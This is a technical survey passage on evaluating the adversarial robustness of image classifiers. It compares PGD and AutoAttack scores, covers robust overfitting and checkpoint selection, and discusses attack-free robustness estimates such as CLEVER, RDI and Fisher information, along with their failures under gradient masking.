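Results from Teymourian and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well accuracy under FGSM predicts accuracy under AutoAttack. They cover 14 adversarial training methods that did not collapse on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. The two accuracies put 68 pairs of methods in the same order and 22 in the opposite order, with one tie, so Kendall's tau is about 0.51. Adding plain FGSM training, which did collapse, lowers it to 0.30. Accuracy under ten-step PGD matches the AutoAttack ranking much more closely, with a tau of 0.93 across the 14 methods. Many of the methods are within a few tenths of a point of each other, so some of these orderings may be due to chance.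 The comparison also uses finished models, not checkpoints of a single run.

The evidence on the gradient and linearity signals is indirect, but it suggests that a more linear loss does not always mean a more robust model. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with ELLE, which penalises curvature. As they raised the penalty weight from 1,000 to 20,000, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell at every increase, from 45.10% to 39.52%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.74% to 73.52%. On PathMNIST, accuracy under PGD went up and down, with its best value of 44.21% at a weight of 16,000. A GradAlign penalty on CIFAR-10 led to 42.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as the 42.48% for random-start FGSM without it.

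A model can have a nearly linear loss because its output barely depends on its input. In six of the ten settings that Teymourian and colleagues tried for the penalty on abnormal adversarial examples, the PathMNIST model scored 18.64% both on clean images and under PGD. They attribute such results to models that predict the most common class for every image. The loss of such a model hardly changes anywhere in the ball, so its ELLE error would be close to zero, and its accuracy under FGSM would exactly match its accuracy under PGD.

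## Validation accuracy under PGD and the choice of checkpoint

Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch of training images to check whether training had collapsed. More commonly, developers run it on validation images, which the network never trains on. After each epoch they attack these images with a few steps of PGD, often ten (PGD-10), and at the end they keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the attacked images.

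Measuring validation accuracy under PGD adds little computation to training. A ten-step attack on 1,000 images takes 10,000 gradient computations. An epoch of adversarial training on the other 49,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 540,000, with ten per image for the attack and one for the weight update. AutoAttack would be far too slow to use instead. If the model still classified half of the 1,000 images correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks, those images alone would need 950,000 gradient computations and 2.5 million queries, which is more than the training epoch itself.

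### Robust overfitting

Developers need to choose a checkpoint because the last one is often not the best. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training for 200 epochs. They started the learning rate, which scales each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. They trained with ten PGD steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255 and also tested with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern they named robust overfitting.

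They found it on four datasets and with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. (SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.) These are accuracies under PGD on test images, and each final figure is an average over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
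| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The ImageNet rows come from continuing to train two published models. The ℓ∞ run was very noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs.

Choosing the CIFAR-10 checkpoint by clean accuracy would have favored the final one, at 86.6%, over the most robust one, at 86.1%. Accuracy on the training images doesn't help either, because robust overfitting shows up only on images the network hasn't trained on.

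The best epoch also varies too much for a fixed rule such as stopping just after the learning rate drops. On SVHN, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack started to fall after the ninth epoch, before any cut in the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the decline smoother but didn't prevent it, and the best checkpoint was worse than with a sudden cut.

To test early stopping without using the test images to choose a checkpoint, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation. They trained a PreActResNet-18, which is smaller than the network that reached 56.8%. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy scored 53.1% on the test images, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. None of the other remedies they tried did better without early stopping. Training with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, ended at 51.2%,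 and training with mixup, which blends pairs of images, ended at 50.9%.

Early stopping also accounted for an apparent advance in training methods. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, had reached 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Its code stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they kept the best checkpoint from ordinary PGD training, with the same architecture and attack, it reached 57.7%. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can therefore create a difference of several points unrelated to the methods.

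### Robust overfitting in recent work

Later papers mostly confirm these observations but disagree about the cause. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, used the same learning-rate schedule on CIFAR-10 and found that the robust generalization gap stayed close to zero for the first 100 epochs and grew after the first learning-rate cut. So accuracy on the training batches is about as informative as accuracy on validation images during the first half of such a run, but training accuracy becomes misleading after the cut.

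Robust overfitting also depends on the perturbation limit, ε. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 and finds much less robust overfitting at 2/255 than at the larger values. Researchers have attributed robust overfitting to noisy labels, to the losses on particular training examples and, in that paper, to the features the network learns for each class.

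*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that withstood attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one, even though the network still classified the clean versions correctly. It proposes that the network keeps the useful features but also memorises noise in the training data, which reduces the margin on these test images until an attacker can overcome it. This would explain why clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10.

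*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, a recent optimiser, on networks that have to withstand several types of perturbation at once. Muon reached about 40–44% robust accuracy by epochs 10–15, when standard stochastic gradient descent was still at 25–35%, but several Muon runs overfitted later. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by robust validation accuracy, measured against all the perturbation types together, instead of by clean accuracy or by taking the last epoch.

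### How much a PGD score overstates robustness

The evidence on robust overfitting concerns accuracy on new inputs. Validation accuracy under PGD can accurately predict PGD accuracy on new inputs and still overestimate accuracy under a stronger attack in the same perturbation set.

When Croce and Hein re-evaluated published defences with AutoAttack, most of the original papers had relied on PGD or something weaker. The 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 fall into two groups. For 16 of them, AutoAttack accuracy was within six points of the reported accuracy, and the average drop was 3.0 points. The other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points. No model was in between. Five of the 25 are shown here:

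| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.28% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

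The first two rows are ordinary PGD training, and the second adds early stopping. Their reported scores were three and almost five points too high. The remaining rows are defences that change the training procedure or the loss in other ways.

The reported scores would have been a poor guide for choosing among all 25 models. The two highest, 68.7% and 66.9%, belong to models that rank 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Kendall's tau between reported and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.36 for all 25 models and 0.85 for the 16 with small drops, although selecting those 16 by their drops guarantees some agreement. High clean accuracy was a fair warning sign of a large drop in this collection. Clean accuracy was above 89% for eight of the nine models with large drops and for only one of the other 16.

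A drop in accuracy between two evaluations can come from testing different checkpoints rather than from a stronger attack. Croce and Hein also list a CIFAR-100 network by Rice and colleagues with a reported accuracy of 28.1% but only 18.95% under AutoAttack, an unusually large drop for ordinary adversarial training. The 28.1% comes from the best checkpoint, which had a clean accuracy of 52.7%. The network that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 53.83% and scored 20.57% under APGD-CE, which is closer to the results at the end of that training run (54.1% clean and 21.4% under PGD). Much of the drop may therefore come from robust overfitting in a later checkpoint.

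### Why some scores were so far off

One cause is an attack that takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size. The reported accuracy of the network by Mustafa and colleagues was 32.32%, but APGD-CE cut it to 8.16% using the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so a better-run version of PGD would have exposed most of the problem. More steps don't always help. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, and even after 1,000 iterations it can be lower than the loss APGD reaches. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes accuracy under fixed-step PGD as particularly sensitive to how the attack is set up.

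On average, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than switching from PGD to APGD. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, PGD with momentum, a well-chosen fixed step and the cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. APGD left 54.00% with the same loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss.

Cross-entropy can fail badly as an attack loss. The network by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE, but 0.00% when the same procedure used the DLR loss and targeted particular wrong classes. This is probably because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, a problem the DLR loss avoids. The network by Atzmon and colleagues also has this problem, and Croce and Hein made ordinary PGD much more effective against it by dividing the output scores by a constant.

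Targeting particular wrong classes can also make an attack stronger. On a network by Zhang and Xu, accuracy was 49.40% under untargeted APGD-DLR with five restarts and 37.54% under the targeted version with nine target classes. For the network by Mądry and colleagues, the difference was under two percentage points. If gradient masking caused the large gap on Zhang and Xu's network, extra gradient steps may not strengthen the untargeted attack much.

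APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, is not always stronger than ordinary PGD. With the cross-entropy loss, it did not beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 11 of the 43 models. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that on newer architectures PGD with a fixed step is often stronger than APGD with its standard settings. That result concerns only APGD, which is one part of AutoAttack.

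### What RobustBench adds

RobustBench, the public ranking run by Croce and colleagues, plots the reported accuracy of 54 CIFAR-10 models against their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is again lower for nearly all of them. To be listed, a network must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. The organisers introduced these rules because defences that break them mostly just make gradient-based attacks harder.

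These rules remove many of the models whose PGD scores are most likely to be wrong. Croce and Hein ran nine evaluations of randomised defences, and AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points in seven of them, compared with 13 of 49 for deterministic models. The accuracy of the randomised defence JEM-10 fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. The ranking is therefore good evidence about PGD scores for conventional adversarially trained networks, but generalising from it to all defences would overstate PGD's reliability.

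### A score can be too high and still choose well

An error that all checkpoints share doesn't affect the choice between them, and there is a limit to what unequal errors can cost. Suppose checkpoint i has AutoAttack accuracy Aᵢ and PGD overstates it by eᵢ points. If PGD selects checkpoint i although checkpoint j is better, then Aᵢ + eᵢ ≥ Aⱼ + eⱼ, and therefore

Aⱼ − Aᵢ ≤ eᵢ − eⱼ

The mistake can cost at most the difference between the largest and the smallest overstatement.

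In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used different training methods to train eight versions of a WideResNet-28-10 on each of three datasets, then tested them with several attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD-10 accuracy was between 5.0 and 7.4 points above AutoAttack accuracy, so the method with the highest PGD-10 accuracy could have been at most 2.4 points below the best AutoAttack accuracy. The actual difference was zero on all three datasets, because the same method came first under both attacks.

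The same results also allow a test of the robust generalization gap, which Luo and colleagues measured with PGD-10. Here is Kendall's tau between each measure and AutoAttack accuracy, counting a smaller gap as better:

| Dataset | Test accuracy under PGD-10 | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.43 |

PGD-10 ranked only four pairs of methods in the wrong order, and the methods in each pair were within a quarter of a point under AutoAttack. The gap was a much worse predictor. It detects overfitting, but a network that does badly on both training and test images also has a small gap. With only eight methods per dataset, two of them from the same group, the exact values of tau don't mean much.

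Running PGD for longer would not have closed most of the accuracy gap between PGD and AutoAttack. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the difference between the scores of the correct class and the best wrong class, was within 1.6 to 2.9 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

PGD can be a worse guide for choosing training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) examines stopping the training attack early to make it milder. This improved clean accuracy and kept PGD-10 accuracy about the same, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. A developer who looked only at clean and PGD-10 accuracy would have mistaken the change for an improvement with no drawback.

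### Successive checkpoints of one run

Few studies seem to run both PGD and AutoAttack on successive checkpoints from the same training run. Papers on robust overfitting usually plot PGD accuracy for every epoch and run AutoAttack on one or two checkpoints at most. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define the best checkpoint as the one with the highest test accuracy under PGD-10. Their method raised accuracy by 4 points under PGD-10 and by 3.79 points under AutoAttack, so nearly all of the improvement held under the stronger attack. But this compares two training methods and doesn't show whether the same checkpoint would have had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

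There is some reason to expect that PGD accuracy would often select a checkpoint similar to the one a stronger attack would select. Checkpoints from one run share an architecture, a loss and a training attack, so PGD probably overstates their robustness by more similar amounts than it does for unrelated models. Robust overfitting can also lower robust accuracy by eight points, which is large compared with plausible differences in the overstatement. When the drop is that large, PGD can identify the right part of the run even if it can't distinguish between neighbouring epochs.

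This argument is weaker for training methods that are prone to gradient masking, since choosing the highest PGD accuracy would favor checkpoints on which the attack works badly. A researcher could run AutoAttack on every tenth checkpoint and on all those around the PGD peak, then report how far the chosen checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy falls below the best one's.

### Taking the best of many epochs

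The highest of many noisy validation scores tends to overestimate that checkpoint's true accuracy. Suppose 100 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 53% under PGD, and a developer tested each on 1,000 validation images. The standard error of each score would be about 1.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or four points, above the true accuracy.

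The real bias is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints are similar networks and the developer tests them on the same images. An unusually easy image raises all their scores together, so it has little effect on which checkpoint is chosen. In the experiment by Rice and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint on validation images instead of test images changed the test accuracy by only 0.2 points. That is one run on one dataset, but it suggests that the best-checkpoint scores in their other experiments, where they chose checkpoints on test images, have little bias.

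The bias in the reported accuracy disappears if the developer chooses the checkpoint on one set of images and reports accuracy on another. The bias can grow when researchers reuse the test set for other decisions. Rice and colleagues tried 13 learning-rate schedules and recorded the best test accuracy during each run. The standard schedule reached 53.3% and the best reached 54.0%. Part of that 0.7-point gain could be luck, since the standard error for 10,000 test images is about 0.5 points.

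Some variation between epochs is much larger than sampling noise. When the same researchers added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 training, robust accuracy averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. Most of this variation must come from real differences between sets of weights. A validation set of 1,000 images could detect many of these differences, whereas keeping the last checkpoint would leave robustness to chance.

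### PGD and AutoAttack side by side

Researchers now often use PGD to choose the checkpoint and AutoAttack to measure its robustness. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) runs PGD on validation images every epoch for early stopping, then tests the final models with APGD-CE and AutoAttack.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) also uses PGD to select checkpoints and other attacks to test them, in this case for a fast training method on CIFAR-10. Each run lasts 100 epochs and keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, measured after every epoch. That checkpoint is then tested on the full test set with AutoAttack and a constraint-relaxation attack. Over four runs, accuracy averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and 50.44% under the other attack. AutoAttack's last two components, FAB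 and Square Attack, found no adversarial examples that its two PGD variants had missed, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

Under AutoAttack, the new method scored 0.35 points higher than NuAT and 0.46 higher than LIET, another fast method. PGD-10 scores could not support claims about differences this small, because PGD-10 can overstate robustness by a point or two more for one method than for another. They may still be good enough for picking a checkpoint within each run.

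Running all of AutoAttack takes too much compute for some researchers, even for a final evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, which gives accuracies about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench ranking. A developer could run a similar reduced version on validation images for the five or ten checkpoints with the best PGD scores. This would identify a checkpoint that scores well only because PGD fails on it, and would take much less compute than attacking the checkpoint from every epoch.

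## Estimates of the distance to the decision boundary without an attack

Robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack is too high whenever the attack misses an adversarial example. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate, without running an attack, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, which Bastani and colleagues called pointwise robustness. The best-known estimates compare the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score) with how fast the margin can fall as the image changes.

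### Margin divided by slope

A linear classifier with two inputs might have a margin of 3x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant, with a value of 1 at the current input. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit does best by moving directly against the gradient, so the margin falls by 5 per unit of distance and reaches zero at a distance of 1/5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can lower both inputs by the full amount at once, so the margin falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit and reaches zero at a distance of 1/7.

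The ℓ2 distance therefore depends on the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the ℓ∞ distance depends on the sum of the absolute values of its components. In general, the ℓp distance depends on the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point. Let g be the margin over one particular wrong class, and let L be the largest gradient norm anywhere within a distance R of the image x. L is called the local Lipschitz constant. Inside the ball, the margin can't change by more than L times the distance moved, so

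g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g(x)/L. No adversarial example of that class is therefore closer than

min(g(x)/L, R)

The limit R is needed because L covers only the gradients inside the ball. The smallest such value over all wrong classes is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The true distance can be larger, because the margin doesn't have to fall at the steepest slope all the way. In the invented margin used earlier to explain how FGSM fails, 1 − 8t + 8t², the slope between the clean image and the full step is never steeper than 8, so the margin can't reach zero before t = 1/8. It reaches zero at about t = 0.146.

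### CLEVER

The difficult part is finding L, since nobody can check every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate it from random samples. They call the resulting score CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For one image and one wrong class, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball around the image and compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each.
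2. Keep the largest of these norms.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin at the image by this estimate, and replace the result with R if it is larger than R.

If the fitted endpoint is 5 and the margin is 1, the score is 0.2.

Simply taking the largest sampled norm would tend to underestimate L, and so overestimate the distance, because a sample can't contain a value above the true maximum. Extreme value theory offers a correction. The maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions, and the reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper endpoint. Its cumulative distribution is

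G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

where a is the endpoint, b sets the width and c the shape.

On every network Weng and colleagues tried, a goodness-of-fit test was consistent with this distribution for at least 93% of the images. This supports the choice of distribution for the points they sampled, but those points may not be the most relevant. They drew points uniformly from a ball of radius 5. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, half the volume of an ℓ2 ball of this radius lies within about 0.001 of its surface, whereas the nearest known adversarial examples were typically about 0.2 from the original image. The sampled gradients therefore come almost entirely from images altered much more than an attacker needs.

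### How CLEVER compares with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested 11 finished networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which looks for a small perturbation that changes the class, and with an iterated version of FGSM. The distance an attack finds is an upper limit on the true distance, so a correct lower bound can't exceed it. These are average ℓ2 distances when any wrong class counts as a success:

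| Network | Distance found by CW | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, seven layers | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, seven layers, defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, seven layers, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers, defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
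| CIFAR-10, seven layers, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

Defensive distillation retrains a network on output probabilities instead of plain labels, and a bounded ReLU caps the output of each unit. The scores are all below the CW distances, as they should be, and they rank the three seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks correctly. Kendall's tau between the scores and the CW distances is 0.67 for the four CIFAR-10 networks and 0.33 for the four MNIST networks, though four networks are too few for a reliable figure.

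The gap is much wider in the ℓ∞ norm, where the iterated FGSM attack found adversarial examples at distances 3 to 13 times the CLEVER score. The bound may be loose, or a better attack may exist, and the comparison doesn't show which.

Some of the scores are certainly wrong, because they exceed the distance of an adversarial example that CW found. With a random target class on ImageNet, this happened for 2% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50 and for 23% on Inception-v3, although the excess was usually small. On the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, even the average score was too high when the target was the least likely class. It was 3.312, while the adversarial examples that CW found had an average distance of 2.349. A capped unit has no gradient above its cap, so this could be a mild case of gradient masking, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

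### Whether a developer could log it

Weng and colleagues computed CLEVER only on finished networks, and in this form it is impractical to log during training because it takes so much computation. An estimate for one image and one wrong class takes 512,000 gradient computations, almost as many as the 540,000 in an epoch of ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On one GTX 1080 Ti GPU, a batch of 1,024 took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, so the 500 batches in one estimate would take about 42 minutes.

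They found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, which cuts the time to between four and eight minutes. Even with 50 batches, scoring 100 images against one wrong class each would take as many gradient computations as nine epochs of CIFAR-10 training.

A much smaller version is practical. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) samples only 100 points per image, within a radius of 0.1. For 500 images, that is 50,000 gradient computations, or about a tenth of an epoch. The method took less than a third as long as a 20-step PGD attack on a ResNet-18. But fewer samples are more likely to miss the steepest gradients, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

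### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and constructed a network on which CLEVER fails. He starts with an ordinary, vulnerable network g and puts a staircase function in front of it:

f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

With c = 255, the staircase rounds each pixel value up to a multiple of 1/255, which barely changes an 8-bit image, so the new network is about as vulnerable as the old one. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never falls on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero. The estimate of L is then zero, and the CLEVER score takes its maximum value, R. For the linear classifier above, the true ℓ2 distance would stay at about 0.2, but with R = 5 the score would be 5.

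A possible defence of CLEVER is that it applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. The function now meets the condition, with a slope of 1/δ on the ramps, and a random pixel value lands on a ramp with probability δ. Scoring one CIFAR-10 image involves about 1.6 billion sampled pixel values, so δ would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for fewer than one of them to land on a ramp on average. In theory, δ can be arbitrarily small.

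The same failure can occur without a deliberate trick. If the sigmoid units inside a network saturate, their gradients can become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so a developer who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had used to attack image-cleaning defences. BPDA gives the staircase a nonzero gradient, that of the original network at the rounded image (∇g evaluated at h(x)).

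They tested this on a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network for ImageNet, with 100 images. One input transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. These are the average ℓ2 scores for three choices of wrong class:

| Input transformation | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
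| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

With BPDA, the transformations lower the CLEVER score by 19–28% instead of raising it, so the score doesn't overstate the network's robustness.

This solves the problem when the developer knows which step masks the gradients and has a differentiable substitute for it. Goodfellow had already written that a user who knew the cause might get reasonable estimates, for example by removing the staircase. His broader concern was masking that nobody has noticed, which the experiment doesn't include.

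Weng and colleagues address other forms of masking with arguments. They compute gradients from a network's output scores instead of its probabilities, which avoids saturation in the final layer but not in sigmoid units deeper in the network. They also expect random sampling to reach points outside a small masked region around the image. This is plausible, but sampling wouldn't help if the masking extended across the whole ball. They suggest that Goodfellow's concern is about attackers who estimate gradients from small differences in the output. But exact differentiation also gives zero on every flat part of his staircase, so his example doesn't depend on how the gradients are computed.

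The paper also introduces a second-order score, which adds an estimate of the largest curvature in the ball. With the least likely class as the target, this score averaged 0.051 on a small CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.057 for the original score, so it was not clearly tighter. It also wouldn't detect the staircase by itself, since a flat step has no curvature.

### Gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that the design of a defence makes unavoidable, and they describe three causes. They distinguish it from masking that a network learns, for instance when training makes its gradients point the wrong way.

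Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because part of the network isn't differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. An ordinary attack can't follow gradients through this step, but BPDA replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

The gradient of a randomised defence changes each time it is computed. A defence by Xie and colleagues randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Their strongest attack left it with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

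Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long optimisation loop on each image. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Adversarial training can work poorly on a model that masks its gradients, as it did with thermometer encoding. Its inventors designed an attack for the encoded inputs, trained against it and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Under BPDA, accuracy was 30%, lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD training without the encoding. The training attack was too weak to make the network robust to a better one, so a developer who compared the two models by their accuracy under the attacks used in training would have chosen the less robust model.

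Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients work better than attacks that use them.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't increase the attack's success.

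The thermometer-encoded network showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the attack that used its own gradients reduced it only to 80%. The list doesn't cover every case. When FGSM training collapses, iterative attacks work far better than one-step attacks, which is the reverse of the first sign. The last sign does appear in models with epsilon overfitting, which can fail on a small FGSM step but withstand a larger one.

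A distance estimate such as CLEVER uses only the size of the gradients, so gradient masking affects it differently than it affects an attack. Zero gradients make the estimate too large, and exploding gradients make it too small. Gradients of normal size that point in a direction unhelpful to an attack may have little effect on the estimate. For example, the invented margin that defeats FGSM has steep slopes that still give a correct lower bound of 1/8. CLEVER might therefore detect a collapse that does not show up in accuracy under FGSM, but none of the CLEVER experiments above includes a collapsed network.

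*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking is a matter of degree and that researchers need a way to measure it, much as they use validation accuracy to detect ordinary overfitting. Developers could check such a measure before relying on a distance estimate, which would address Goodfellow's complaint about silent failures.

### The Robustness Difference Index

A later measure avoids gradients altogether. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose the Robustness Difference Index, which depends on how tightly a network groups clean images of the same class. They represent each image by a vector from near the end of the network and sort the images by the class that the network predicts. They then compute two distances:

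- IntraD is the average distance from an image's vector to the centre of its class, averaged over the classes.
- InterD is the average distance from the class centres to the mean of all the centres.

The index is

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

RDI lies between −1 and 1. A higher value is supposed to mean more robustness, because images in tight, well-separated groups should be far from the decision boundary. For example, if InterD is 10 and IntraD is 6, RDI is 0.4.

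RDI needs only one forward pass for each clean image and took 4.43 seconds on average, compared with 133.39 seconds for a PGD attack. A developer could easily log it after every epoch, but Song and colleagues tested only finished models and mention its use in training as future work.

The RDI paper compares RDI with attack success on five image datasets, using six or seven architectures for each, and on one speech dataset with five models. For the images, it averages the success rates of PGD, CW, Square Attack and a randomised version of FGSM. The paper doesn't give a correlation coefficient, but Kendall's tau calculated from its results is 1.00 on all six datasets, meaning that RDI ranks the models in exactly the same order as their average accuracy under attack. RDI's predecessor, ROBY, also uses distances within and between classes, but its tau on CIFAR-10 is only 0.07.

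Clean accuracy worked as well as RDI on CIFAR-100 (tau = 1.00) and nearly as well on Tiny ImageNet (0.90), but it failed on CIFAR-10 (−0.20) and MNIST (−0.47), so RDI adds information on those two datasets.

This perfect record is less impressive, however, because the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation limit was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, but PGD took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel value by at most a quarter of the limit from its starting point. The six networks, all trained without adversarial examples, kept 9–25% accuracy on average. Athalye and colleagues reduced an undefended network with thermometer encoding to 0% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 and found it no more robust than standard networks. A strong attack at 0.1 would probably bring all six networks close to 0% accuracy, which would leave no ranking to predict.

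The gradient-free Square Attack also succeeded more often than PGD on all 18 models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, which is one of the five warning signs of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, the short PGD steps alone could explain this.

Song and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, and they didn't test a model with deliberately masked gradients. They found that adversarial training raised RDI for almost all models, but they didn't rank the adversarially trained models against one another. A staircase in front of the network wouldn't raise RDI much, because it barely changes the vectors of clean images. But RDI doesn't measure how far a small change to an image moves its vector, so two networks with identical vectors for clean images have the same RDI even if one is far more sensitive to perturbations.

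### The Fisher-information measure

Zhang and colleagues return to gradients, but use those of the output probabilities. For an image x and class probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the Fisher information matrix is

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇ₓ log pₖ)(∇ₓ log pₖ)ᵀ

For a small perturbation δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and perturbed output probabilities is approximately ½ δᵀF(x)δ. The largest eigenvalue of F(x) therefore measures how much a small step in the worst direction can change the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues average this eigenvalue over the images, and a lower average is supposed to mean more robustness. They also report the average of its reciprocal, for which higher is better.

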